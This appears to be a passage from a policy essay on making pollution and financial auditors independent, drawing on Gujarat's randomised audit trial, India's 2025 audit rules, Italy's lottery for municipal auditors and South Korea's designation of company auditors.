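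The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the board's records suggest this was because it rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% where the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

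The size of the effect also depends on a few plants. Several plants in the old scheme had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of all readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. This seems reasonable, but the direction of the effect is still better established than its size.

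Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. Because they lacked good Indian estimates, they valued the pollution reductions using pollution charges in China and Colombia. In the 3ie version, $4,537 of the $7,275 total benefit comes from less dust in the air, but in the journal article they could not distinguish the combined change in air pollutants from zero. They acknowledge in the article that they cannot rule out that the scheme brought no net benefit. The running costs are easier to estimate. They calculate that proper auditing costs about $400 more per plant per year and backchecks cost $180.

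### Extra government inspections

Over the same period, the researchers tested whether more visits by the regulator would help. They hired recently retired board staff to inspect a randomly chosen half of a larger sample of about 960 plants. The chosen plants received an average of 3.14 inspections a year, compared with 1.39 for the rest.

The inspectors found more violations. The board cited the extra-inspection plants more than twice as often as the others and sent them nearly twice as many closure warnings, but it was barely more likely to cut off their utilities. In the preliminary results, the extra-inspection plants' pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant.

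Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance ultimately increased only slightly. They attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. Left to itself, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

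The estimated effect of inspections was about half that of audits, but both estimates were imprecise enough that the difference could be chance, so the results don't establish that audits work and inspections don't. The extra inspections also went to plants chosen at random, so they are weak evidence of what the board could achieve if it had more inspectors and could decide where to send them. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from picking a lenient one, but choosing which plants to inspect at random can waste visits if the regulator already has a good idea of where the worst pollution is. Yearly audits avoid this problem because every plant gets one.

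### Which part made the difference

The trial cannot separate the effects of the lottery, the pool, the fee and the backchecks, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues say that the sample was too small to test each one separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with some checking. If a lottery assigned auditors but left the fee open to bargaining, the fee might not cover the cost of the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

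The best clue to the separate effects of these changes comes from accuracy pay, because it began a year after the others. Over 2009, the pollution auditors reported at plants in the new scheme gradually declined, as it would if the plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend. Nothing similar happened under the old scheme.

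This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but several other things happened at about the same time. The researchers held a new draw, and the number of audit firms under the new scheme rose from 18 to 27. Each auditor also learned how the accuracy formula would have scored its first-year work, which might have improved its reporting even without a bonus. The bonus can't explain the whole result, since auditors under the new scheme were already reporting higher pollution in 2009.

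The evidence that the checks mattered is weaker. After engineers unexpectedly backchecked an auditor at a plant in the old scheme, the auditor's later reports on old-scheme plants became more accurate. Auditors in the new scheme, who had known about the checks for nearly two years, showed no similar change. Evidence on a lottery without the other changes has to come from elsewhere, mainly Italy.

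The trial also did not settle who would pay for a permanent scheme. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so plants in the new scheme had no audit fee to resist or negotiate down. The 3ie report proposes charging the plants and treating non-payment as an offence, much as the board already does with fees for environmental permits. This sounds workable, but a permanent levy would give industry a reason to lobby for a lower fee, and the trial, with its two years of research funding, could not show how the board would respond.

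The auditors may not have been typical either, since they volunteered for a scheme that paid nearly twice the going rate. The same-auditor comparison shows that the terms of the job changed their behaviour, but it covers only audit firms that wanted to join. A compulsory scheme would include others, including some that had made a business of selling cheap reports. On the other hand, a permanent scheme could threaten auditors with the loss of many years' work, rather than the single year at stake in the trial.

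Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results could weaken over time if auditors start colluding with the engineers who check them. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, they suggest assigning it for more than one year. They thought the scheme less useful for Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly non-profit institutions with stronger reputations to protect.

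### How Gujarat changed its own scheme

The board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012. The High Court, which had created the audits, also had to agree, and it did so in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that new guidelines would require the board to assign auditors randomly and have their work double-checked for accuracy.

According to J-PAL, the board adopted the lottery across the state in March 2015, using software that assigns an auditor to each plant automatically, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in the match. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit and can no longer bargain over the fee. J-PAL doesn't mention a central pool, so plants seem to have gone back to paying for their own audits.

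3ie found in 2019 that the board had not introduced the field checks. Board officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves, and nobody had engaged the engineering colleges to repeat measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted the suggestions that were feasible and left the rest for later. Officials gave no specific reason for omitting the checks. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have used their influence.

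By the researchers' own reasoning, this was a risky part to omit. Under the permanent scheme, a plant can't replace a strict auditor, but an auditor can still accept the fixed fee and make up a plausible number without visiting the plant. A desk review would miss this unless the number looked odd, and figures just under the limit had looked normal for years. The 80% fall in false reports came from a scheme with unannounced checks and, by the time the researchers measured it, pay for accuracy, so it isn't a valid estimate for the scheme Gujarat has run since 2015. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives any later measure of accuracy.

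Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but in 2019 both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance once a year. Neither had a body of outside auditors to assign, and 3ie thought that firms could challenge any change in court under the state rules then in force. Gujarat was unusual in already having two decades of court-ordered audits, which everyone agreed were failing.

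### India's national rules of 2025

On 29 August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which extended random assignment of auditors to the national level and came into force the same day. Under Rule 13, the assignment of auditors to specific projects "shall be done by a random assignment method". The rules cover a much wider range of activities than the Gujarat scheme. A designated agency certifies and registers auditors and publishes the register. An auditor cannot examine a project in which it has a financial interest or audit its own work.

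Other parts of the rules make it unclear how widely this requirement applies. Rule 3 allows registered auditors to do audits that government bodies assign, but also audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm responsible for the project. Auditors may also verify a firm's own compliance reports. Before taking any task, an auditor must sign an undertaking on conflicts of interest, and the rules expressly allow the firm to assign that task.

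One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply the lottery only to audits that government bodies order. Rule 4 supports this reading, because it lets auditors enter premises and collect samples only when a government body has assigned the project. But rule 13 makes no such distinction. If firms can choose the auditors whose reports regulators accept as proof of compliance, much of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed would return.

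The rules also do not settle who pays. Rule 14 leaves the size of the audit fee and the method of payment to government guidelines, which bind the auditors. This would allow a fixed price, a central pool or direct payment by the firm. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends pooled fees so that the audited firm does not pay its auditor directly. It also recommends that auditors rotate and that regulators order repeat audits according to risk.

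*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for dividing authority unevenly between auditors and regulators and for limiting public access to findings. Both criticisms have some basis in the rules. If a registered auditor and a government official reach different conclusions about a site, the official's report prevails. Auditors must also keep project information confidential, and unauthorised disclosure counts as misconduct. People living near a plant may therefore know that it was audited but not what the auditor found.

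The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change relies largely on the threat of losing registration to keep auditors honest. The designated agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the provision that sets out its duties does not call for repeat measurements. An auditor who falsifies data can face suspension or a permanent ban. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat under the old scheme, yet they reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, although engineers found that most did not.

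## Choosing the auditor by lottery

A lottery takes the choice of auditor away from the client without giving it to an official. The Gujarat trial could not isolate the lottery's effect. Italy has chosen its municipalities' auditors by lottery since 2012. The municipalities still pay the auditors on the same national scale as before, and the reform added no repeat checks, so it comes closer to testing the lottery alone. Two studies of the reform reached different conclusions about whether local finances looked better or worse afterwards.

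### How a draw works

A regulator that wanted to assign laboratories to plants by lottery could do it in seven steps.

1. It builds a register. Laboratories apply, and the regulator admits those with the required licence.
2. It sorts them into competence bands, so that a beginner can't draw the largest or most complicated plant.
3. Before each draw, it removes any laboratory with a tie to the plant, such as a shared owner or a recent consulting contract.
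4. It adjusts for capacity. A laboratory with four teams might get four tickets, or the regulator might cap the number of plants per team and leave out those that have reached the cap.
5. It holds the draw in public and draws reserves as well as a winner. An official who can quietly repeat the draw until a convenient name comes up is just a new person to please.
6. If the winner refuses or turns out to have a conflict, the job goes to the first reserve. The plant can't pick among the names. The regulator also has to discourage refusals without a good reason, or laboratories will turn down difficult plants and wait for easy ones.
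7. It fixes the term in advance, and neither side can shorten or extend it. The next draw starts again from the full list.

Suppose that K laboratories are eligible for the dye works, each with one ticket, and that the regulator makes a fresh draw at the end of every term. Then

P(return after an honest report) = P(return after a false report) = 1/K

The difference between these two probabilities, d in the earlier model, is zero. Giving bigger laboratories extra tickets changes the odds, but d is still zero because the number of tickets doesn't depend on the report either.

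With K = 100, the laboratory has a 1% chance of returning, so if terms last three years, it will audit the dye works about once every 300 years on average. With K = 3, its chance is 33%, or about once every nine years. In principle d is still zero, but a flaw in the rules does much more harm when the pool is small. Suppose the plant may strike one name before each draw. With three names, it can strike the laboratory that reported the dust, whose chance of returning falls from 33% to zero. If it instead strikes a rival of a lenient laboratory, the lenient laboratory's chance rises to 50%. With a hundred names, the same veto changes either chance by about one percentage point or less. A plant that repeatedly deals with the same three laboratories can also trade favours with them over the years.

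The result depends on clients being unable to influence who is on the register. If a plant can get a laboratory removed by complaining, the laboratory risks all its future work by reporting honestly. A lottery also doesn't stop a client from offering the selected laboratory a consulting job.

### The Italian reform

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) describes the system that Italy replaced. Since 1990, every municipality has needed an outside auditor, usually a self-employed accountant. Those with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants, about 90% of the total, have one auditor, and larger ones have a board of three. Auditors check the accounts and advise on the budget while the town is drafting it, and their association counts more than 200 tasks a year. They report to the town council and to the national Court of Auditors, which can start proceedings against a town that breaks the rules.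 Before the reform, the council appointed the auditor for three years and could renew the appointment once. The mayor always has a majority in the council, so the mayor in effect chose the auditor.

Italian towns can't default, and their deficits count towards the national budget. In August 2011, at the height of the European debt crisis, the government took away their power to appoint their own auditors. The Ministero dell'Interno's *Decreto 15 febbraio 2012, n. 23* (2012), a regulation from the interior ministry, set up the register of auditors and the rules for selecting them. Accountants apply to join, and can be drawn for different towns depending on their experience. The last column of the table comes from the Ministero dell'Interno's *Riepilogo regionale elenco 2024 per fascia di enti locali* (2024), which reports 13,773 registered auditors for 7,202 local bodies.

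| Inhabitants | Minimum years as a certified accountant | Earlier appointments as a municipal auditor | Local bodies in the band, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,999 | 2 | none | 4,530 |
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 5 | 1 | 1,958 |
| 15,000 or more | 10 | 2 | 714 |

At least two months before its auditor's term ends, the town notifies the prefecture, the local office of the interior ministry. The prefecture then holds a public session, before the prefect or a delegate, at which a computer draws three names for each vacant post (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020, *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*). The council must appoint the first. It can move to the second only if the first refuses or is ineligible, for example because they recently sat on the council, are a local official or already hold eight such posts.

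About 20% of the auditors drawn first refused. In fewer than 3% of towns, all the candidates refused and the prefecture had to draw again. Vannutelli found that refusals were more common when the town was over an hour's drive from the auditor's home. Refusals were unrelated to the town's financial health, so auditors don't seem to have been avoiding towns in financial trouble.

Towns switched to the lottery at different times because sitting auditors served out their terms. A town that had appointed its auditor in August 2011 got its first auditor chosen by lottery in September 2014. Barone and colleagues found that 4% of towns held their first draw in December 2012, 20% in 2013, 31% in 2014 and 45% in 2015. Because these dates followed from old appointment calendars that mayors couldn't change, researchers can compare how finances changed in towns that had switched with how they changed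 over the same years in towns still waiting. This method is called difference-in-differences. Larger towns tended to switch a little earlier, so Vannutelli let each size group follow its own trend.

### Fewer local ties and more property tax

According to Vannutelli, 57% of auditors got a second term in the same town under the old system, compared with 1% under the lottery. Barone and colleagues put the lottery figure at 0.3%. Both lottery figures are about what one would expect when each draw has between a hundred and several hundred names.

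Other links between auditors and the towns they audited also became rarer. The share of auditors who lived in the town fell from 32% to 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The average journey from the auditor's home to the town rose from 17 to 62 minutes.

Vannutelli then looked at the accounts of 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. After a municipality got an auditor drawn by lottery, its debt repayments rose by about 9% and its net surplus improved by €16 per inhabitant, or 8%. Her measure of net surplus leaves out grants from other levels of government and interest on old debt. By that measure the average municipality ran a deficit of €195 per inhabitant, so the improvement was typically a smaller deficit. Both effects appeared in the auditor's first year and lasted through the three-year term.

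The money came from tax, since current spending didn't change. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, or over €30 per inhabitant, while the tax rate stayed the same. The increase was larger in towns with more undeclared homes or more buildings missing from the land registry, which suggests that towns began to pursue owners they had previously ignored. Auditors can press for this because reviewing a town's tax collection is part of their job. The tax that towns had collected by the end of the year rose by nearly as much as the tax they had billed. This matters because a town can inflate a revenue forecast more easily than it can inflate the money it has received.

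The rise in debt repayments doesn't by itself show that towns ended up owing less, because new borrowing also rose, by more than 22%. Vannutelli thinks that towns used part of the new borrowing to replace old loans at lower interest rates. She also warns that the borrowing figure may be too high because of an earlier trend.

The size of the main effects depends on the method. When Vannutelli allowed each region to follow its own trend, the improvement in the surplus dropped from €16 to €9 and the rise in repayments from 9% to 4%. An alternative estimator gave about €7 and 6%. All of these estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the figures of 8% and 9% are near the top of the plausible range. Towns near one with a drawn auditor also improved before their own draw, which biases the estimates downward. Leaving those neighbours out of the comparison nearly doubled the estimates.

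She has separate evidence from before the reform that mayors misused their power to choose the auditor. A mayor's term lasts five years and an auditor's three, so some mayors spent part of their term with a predecessor's auditor. Towns ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in years when the sitting mayor had chosen the auditor. This suggests a milder remedy, which is to stagger the terms so that mayors inherit their auditors more often. However, the lottery's effect was about twice as large as the effect of inheriting an auditor on the surplus, and four times as large on debt repayments.

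### A study that found the opposite

Barone and colleagues studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per inhabitant. Towns with auditors chosen by lottery also failed slightly more of the official tests of financial distress, while their interest payments as a share of revenue didn't change. They interpreted the worse figures as a sign that auditors who no longer needed reappointment had stopped approving flattering accounts, much as auditors in Gujarat began to report more pollution.

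| | Vannutelli | Barone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | Revenue minus spending, without grants or interest | All revenue minus all spending |
| Municipalities | 5,603 in the 15 ordinary regions | About 8,000 in all 20 regions |
| Comparison group | Towns still waiting for their first draw | Towns in the special regions, and ordinary towns that switched at other times |
| Change in surplus per inhabitant | Up €16 | Down €34 to €42 |

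Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of comparison group. The national lottery did not apply to Italy's five regions with special autonomy. Barone and colleagues used towns in those regions as a comparison group that never switched to the lottery. Vannutelli left them out because these regions set their own fiscal rules. The law that created the lottery also tightened the fiscal rules and cut grants for 2012, so ordinary and special regions could have diverged for reasons unrelated to auditors.

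Barone and colleagues' own checks support this explanation. They split their estimate into the comparisons that make it up, counting a town as switched if its drawn auditor had been in place for at least six months before the accounts came up for approval. Comparisons among towns that switched at different times showed a fall of about €7 per inhabitant, while comparisons with the special regions showed a fall of €73. When they required only four months, the comparisons among switching towns showed a rise of €13 instead. Barone and colleagues defend their method by noting that the two groups followed similar paths before the reform, but this can't rule out a divergence that began with the austerity rules.

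Vannutelli repeated their analysis and also found that the net surplus fell, by €24 to €34. She concluded that the special regions were the most likely cause. The different definitions of surplus may also matter, because a cut in grants lowers only one of the measures, but they don't appear to explain the change of sign.

A few extreme values also inflate the result. Without the top and bottom 1% of observations, the fall shrinks to between €9 and €15. In towns with more than 15,000 inhabitants, Barone and colleagues estimate that the surplus rose by €23 to €36 and only the distress index got worse, although they describe the results there as a worsening.

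The evidence that the lottery made accounts more truthful rests on Benford's law. In many naturally occurring sets of figures, the first digit is n with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/n), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent figures tend to miss this pattern, so accounts that stray far from it look suspicious. Nationwide, the lottery made no difference to how closely town accounts followed the law. In central and southern Italy, where mayors had reappointed 65% of their auditors, compared with 46% in the north, the accounts moved closer to it. Their deviation from the law shrank by about 3% on one measure and 9% on the other. This is a small effect in half the country, and a town's first digits can shift for innocent reasons, such as a new mix of spending.

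Even so, Barone and colleagues may be right about some towns. Vannutelli looked at debts that officials had run up outside the approved budget and that the town later admitted and repaid. On average, the lottery made no difference to these repayments. In towns where police had investigated corruption, they rose by roughly a quarter, which suggests that hidden debts were coming to light. A strict auditor can make a town's accounts look worse by exposing old problems and later improve its finances by preventing new ones, so a change in the reported surplus is a poor measure of honesty, whether the surplus rises or falls. Neither study could check the auditors' work against an independent second measurement, as the Gujarat researchers did by taking a second reading at the same chimney.

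Vannutelli's comparison is the more convincing on the narrower question of whether finances improved. The towns she compares were all under the same national rules, and her tax figures support the result.

### New people, distance and the hope of a second term

The lottery changed who did the auditing, where they came from and what they could hope to gain. Vannutelli tried to separate these effects.

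Around 22,000 accountants joined the register, and about 60% of them had never audited a municipality. In towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, chance decided whether the auditor was a newcomer or had municipal experience. Newcomers improved the surplus by about €24 per inhabitant, while experienced municipal auditors improved it very little. But newcomers can't be the whole explanation, because debt repayments also rose by about a fifth in larger towns, which could draw only auditors with municipal experience.

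Distance had a similar effect. The surplus improved by about €28 where the drawn auditor lived at least an hour away, compared with a statistically uncertain €5 where the auditor lived closer. Distance may not explain the whole difference, because remote towns are more likely to draw a distant auditor, and auditors who accept a long journey may be unusually conscientious.

The evidence on reappointment is the weakest of the three, though it bears most directly on the 1/K result. Among auditors chosen by mayors, only those in a first term could hope for a second. If that hope had made them lenient, the lottery should have helped most in towns whose last auditor was in a first term. Debt repayments rose by about 13% in those towns and about 6% in the others, but the surplus improved by much the same amount in both. Second-term auditors could still hope for work from other mayors, which may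 have made the difference smaller.

### The price in expertise

Auditors chosen by lottery had an average of 2.5 years' experience in municipal auditing, down from 6.3, although they had worked as accountants for just as long. Vannutelli suggests that some towns may have become more cautious because they feared what an inexperienced auditor might report. If so, part of the improvement came from that fear rather than from better auditing.

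Vannutelli's newest abstract reports that the effects were larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture, and where auditors had more expertise. She calls this a possible "bias-information trade-off". The expertise result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that newcomers did best in small towns. Both could be true if accounting skill helps, while years of municipal work bring both knowledge and friends in town halls. This is a guess, because the abstract doesn't say how she measured expertise.

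The chance that the public learns of a serious problem is the chance that the auditor notices it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it once noticed. Suppose a mayor's favourite accountant notices 90% of problems but reports only half of those, so the public learns of 45%. If an auditor drawn by lottery notices 70% and reports 90% of those, the public learns of 63%. If the drawn auditor notices only 40%, the public learns of 36%, fewer than with the favourite. A lottery therefore helps when the old auditors were badly compromised and the new ones can still do the work, which is roughly the pattern in the newest abstract.

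A long term reduces the loss of knowledge about the client. On the earlier figures for the dye works ($1,500 for a first visit, $800 for later ones, a fee of $1,000), a laboratory under a yearly lottery would nearly always be on a first visit and would lose $500 each time, so it would refuse the work or skimp on it. With a three-year term, it would spend $3,100 and earn $3,000, so it would nearly break even. The longer term doesn't bring back the old incentive to please the plant, as long as the plant can't end the term early. But it gives the two sides time to grow friendly, and factory auditors recorded somewhat fewer violations on return visits.

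Vannutelli says the Italian reform had no implementation cost. This may be true for the treasury, but auditors now travel nearly four times as long with no change to their pay scale, and they have to learn unfamiliar accounts.

Competence bands are only a rough check on skill. Italy's bands count years and past appointments, but the job can include giving an opinion on a town's derivatives or on the companies it owns, and an accountant can have ten years' experience without having seen either. The accountancy profession was also concerned about who would qualify. Some of these posts had been reserved for its members, but its research institute pointed out that every auditor drawn could now be a registered auditor who was not on the chartered accountants' roll (IRDCEC, 2013).

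Finer bands would match auditors to clients more closely, but each new requirement shrinks K, the number of eligible auditors. Italy has enough auditors to add a few requirements. The Ministero dell'Interno's *Rapporto enti locali / revisori sorteggiabili dall'elenco* (2024) lists 1,243 eligible auditors for the 170 smallest bodies in the northern province of Bergamo, and 106 for the four bodies in the top band in Terni, in central Italy. A sitting auditor in Terni's top band therefore has a chance of just under 1% of being drawn next. If the rules also required experience with derivatives and only one auditor in ten had it, K would fall to about 11 and the chance would rise to 9%. A field with few qualified auditors, such as the evaluation of frontier AI models, starts much nearer to K = 3. A regulator can instead match auditors to clients by judgement, as South Korea's does, but then an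 official has the power to choose the auditor, which nobody has under a lottery.

### Partial reversals

Several special regions later adopted their own draws, which left some choice with local politicians. Regione Friuli Venezia Giulia (2020) says that, to preserve local autonomy, its draw produces a shortlist from which the town picks. The region's register opened in September 2017 with 131 names and had 198 by the end of 2018.

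Choosing from a shortlist brings back some auditor shopping, because a list of three is more likely than a single draw to include a lenient auditor. Auditors also regain a reason to be known as lenient, because that reputation can win them the job once they are on the list. Insiel's technical note on the region's software, *Revisori dei Conti degli Enti Locali FVG* (2023), includes a special procedure for an outgoing auditor who applies to stay. If applying guarantees a place on the list, the town can reward a lenient auditor with a second term almost as easily as before.

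In December 2019, Parliament limited the national lottery by giving town councils back the right to choose the chair of the audit board. Centrone (2022), in *L'organo di revisione presso gli enti locali*, traces the change to an amendment to that year's tax decree, Decree-Law 124/2019, which Parliament converted into Law 157/2019. Only towns with at least 15,000 inhabitants have a board of three, so smaller towns kept the full lottery. Vannutelli reports that large municipalities won the concession while negotiating with the government over the budget.

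Two accountants' associations, ADC and ANC, objected in a press release, *Revisori enti locali via il sorteggio, per il presidente torna la nomina* (2019). They called the amendment an unreasonable step backwards for auditors' independence and said that Italy had adopted the draw because the earlier method had failed. Their members had an interest in keeping open a market that mayors used to control, but Vannutelli's figures support the complaint. The lottery had raised debt repayments most in the towns whose councils regained a say over their auditors. Repayments had risen by about 24% in towns above 15,000 inhabitants and by only 3% in those below 5,000.

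## Appointment of the auditor by a regulator

A regulator can match auditors to firms under a rule that weighs size, skill and capacity. Regulators call this designation. Company accounts vary too much for a lottery, which suits fields where any auditor on the list could do the job. A shipbuilder with foreign subsidiaries, for example, needs a far bigger audit team than a small software company. South Korea is the main example of designation. The United States considered something similar for credit ratings, and the European Commission raised the idea for company audits, but neither adopted it.

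### How a matching rule works

Suppose the regulator in charge of the dye works ranks its plants from largest to smallest. It gives each plant in turn to the laboratory with the highest score, where

score = engineers / (1 + plants already assigned)

Three laboratories have 20, 11 and 6 engineers. The largest gets the first plant, and its score falls to 10. The second laboratory now has the highest score, 11, so it gets the second plant and its score falls to 5.5. After six plants, the largest laboratory has plants 1, 3 and 4, the second has plants 2 and 6, and the smallest has plant 5. The biggest plants went to the biggest laboratories, and the workload roughly follows staff numbers.

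The score doesn't depend on what a laboratory reported last year, so d in the earlier model is zero, as it is under a lottery. But the result is easier to predict than a lottery's, because a laboratory that knows the formula can often work out which plant it will be assigned and approach the manager early. The choice of formula also determines which laboratories prosper. Counting engineers favours large ones, and a minimum size can shut small ones out of the best work. Korea's regulator is now trying to correct this problem in its own rule.

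### Six free years, then three designated ones

South Korea rewrote its External Audit Act in 2017. According to Ji, in *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, the rewrite responded to a 5.7 trillion won accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which the company's auditor had overlooked. Under the new law, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six financial years in a row must accept a designated one for the next three. The rule also covers large unlisted companies managed by their owners, but not companies on Konex, one of the country's stock markets. The Securities and Futures Commission formally appoints the auditor, but the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) handles the process. The first periodic designations applied to the 2020 accounts.

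The authorities can also impose an auditor on a particular company when they see a special need for a fair audit. This second route now accounts for most designations. Yang reports in *금감원, 내년 1193개사 감사인 지정 예고* that in October 2026 the FSS notified 1,193 companies that it would designate auditors for their 2027 accounts, 404 under the six-year rule and 789 by the second route. Of the 382 companies newly designated by the second route, 222 were about to list their shares and 106 had failed a financial test, for example by making an operating loss three years running. Embezzlement and failure to appoint an auditor are also grounds for designation.

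Companies and accounting firms submit the data for the match each September. The September issue of Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025), a newsletter from one of Korea's four largest accounting firms, explains what each side provides. An accounting firm reports how many accountants and quality-control staff it has and how much it could pay in damages. A company lists its auditors for the past six years and says whether it wants an auditor with expertise in its industry. This option covers 11 sectors, including pharmaceuticals, banking and software. If the designated firm lacks that expertise, the company can ask for another firm.

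The regulator sorts accounting firms into four groups, A to D, by size and ability to pay damages. According to Asia Economy's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* (2026), only firms in Group A could audit large listed companies. Firms that break quality rules get penalty points, which reduce the number of companies the regulator assigns to them. These penalties partly replace the market discipline that Arruñada worried would be lost.

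### Exemptions, reassignment and the fee

Since 2025, a company with unusually good controls over its own accounts has been able to defer designation for three years, so it can choose its own auditor for nine years instead of six. Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* (2025) names the first three companies to receive the deferral. Seven private experts scored the applicants, and a company needed at least 800 points. KT&G earned high marks for the 23 people who support its audit committee. A company loses the deferral if it commits accounting fraud in the meantime.

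This exemption rewards good procedures on the assumption that they lead to an independent choice of auditor. The preference for "cultural fit" in the British tender papers gives some reason to doubt that assumption. But designation costs money, and it makes sense to spend less on companies with fewer warning signs.

A company can also ask to replace its designated auditor, on grounds listed in the November issue of Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025). It can request a firm from a higher group or another firm from the same group without showing that anything is wrong. It can request one from a lower group only if it was designated under the six-year rule, is about to list or volunteered for designation. It may make only one such request, in the first year. Separate grounds cover conflicts of interest, a parent and subsidiary that want the same designated auditor, companies under court protection and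 foreign investors whose contracts limit the choice of auditor.

The company must make that free request within two weeks of the advance notice or one week of the official notice, before the new auditor has reported anything. It can therefore use the request to avoid an auditor known for being strict, but not to punish a strict report in the second year. This veto still matters more for the largest companies, because few accounting firms are big enough to audit them.

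The company and the designated auditor still negotiate the fee themselves. They must sign a contract within two weeks of the official notice, though the FSS can extend the deadline if they need longer to agree. But the company can no longer threaten to hire another auditor, and the auditor knows that the law requires an audit. The auditor's independence is fairly safe for three years, but the company has little protection against a high fee.

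### How much of the fee increase came from designation

Lee's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment* cites figures from the Korea Listed Companies Association, which represents the companies that pay the fees. From 2017 to 2021, the average audit fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won to 283 million, and the share of listed companies with a designated auditor rose from 8.4% to 52%. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in one year after it contracted with a designated auditor.

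Two other reforms began at about the same time as designation, so these figures alone don't show that designation was the cause. The Korean Accounting Association, an academic body, examined all three reforms for the Financial Services Commission, the government's main financial regulator. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* (2023) reports the association's findings.

| Reform | Start | What the study found |
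|---|---|---|
| Standard audit hours, which set how long an audit should take for a company's size and industry | 2019 | Auditors earned more for their time. Quality tended to rise with hours, but the study could not tie this to the rule |
| Audits of companies' internal accounting controls | In stages from 2019 | The most expensive reform, with no significant link to whether embezzlement occurred |
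| Periodic designation | In stages from 2020 | Companies lost bargaining power, and designated auditors' fees rose by 44.85% in the first year |

In the study's data, the average fee rose by 84.1% between 2017 and 2021, while audit hours rose by 38.4%. Since the fee is hours multiplied by the hourly price, a little over half of the increase came from longer audits and the rest from a higher hourly price. The standard hours and control audits would probably lengthen audits at every company they covered, designated or not.

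The 44.85% increase comes closer to measuring the effect of designation. Fees across the whole sample grew by about 16% a year on average, so designation may have added about 30 percentage points in its first year. This estimate is rough because the average includes the designated companies. Those companies paid less than others before designation and more afterwards, so only part of the rise was catching up.

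Accountants argued that the old fees had been too low. According to their institute's figures, reported by Ji, the average price of an audit hour fell from 102,000 won in 2008 to 78,000 in 2017 and had recovered only to 98,000 by 2020. Academics told the regulator that some earlier fees had been too low for a normal audit. Gujarat had the same problem on a smaller scale, and a higher price was part of the remedy there too. The low earlier fees explain why fees needed to rise, but they don't show that the designated auditors raised them to the right level.

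### Whether audits improved

Nobody repeated these audits as the engineers did in Gujarat, so researchers have had to judge quality indirectly. One of the Korean Accounting Association's measures was discretionary accruals. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in, partly because it records some sales before customers pay. Accountants call these differences accruals. Researchers use a regression to predict a normal level for each company and treat the remainder as the managers' doing:

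discretionary accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − predicted accruals

If a company reports a profit of 100 and a cash flow of 70, its accruals are 30. If the regression predicts accruals of 22, the discretionary part is the remaining 8. A discretionary part close to zero suggests that managers have done little to adjust the profit, but a large one may only mean that the regression predicted badly.

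By this measure, accounts were better in 2019 and 2020 than before. They also improved in the year before a company's designation. The designated auditor can't have caused that improvement, since it hadn't started work. The outgoing auditor may have become stricter because it knew a new auditor would soon read its files. Company representatives concluded that replacing the auditor had helped, but having the regulator designate the new one had not.

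The study also measured how often the audit substantially changed the company's draft accounts, for instance by moving net income by more than 5%. Such adjustments were more common after the reforms. This could mean that auditors caught more errors, or that they insisted on more cautious accounting to protect themselves. The association found no clear improvement in quality overall and recommended that the government re-examine the reforms regularly.

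Kim and Kim reach a more favourable result in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, a recent paper in *Accounting and Finance*. They look at earnings smoothing, in which managers move profit from good years to bad ones so that the company seems steadier than it is. Designation was associated with better reporting on this measure, and the result held with other measures and research designs. The effect varied with the auditor's characteristics. This too is indirect evidence, because a stable business has smooth profits without manipulation, but the agreement across measures makes it more convincing.

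The Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants published two studies with contrasting average results in the same issue of its journal in September 2025. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) followed companies on Korea's two main stock markets from 2017 to 2022. After adjusting for differences between companies and years, it found that audit quality fell on average when a designated auditor took over, but improved at companies that had previously kept the same auditor for six years or more. The law counts six years in which a company chose its own auditor, even if it changed auditors during that time. The study recommends counting only years with the same auditor.

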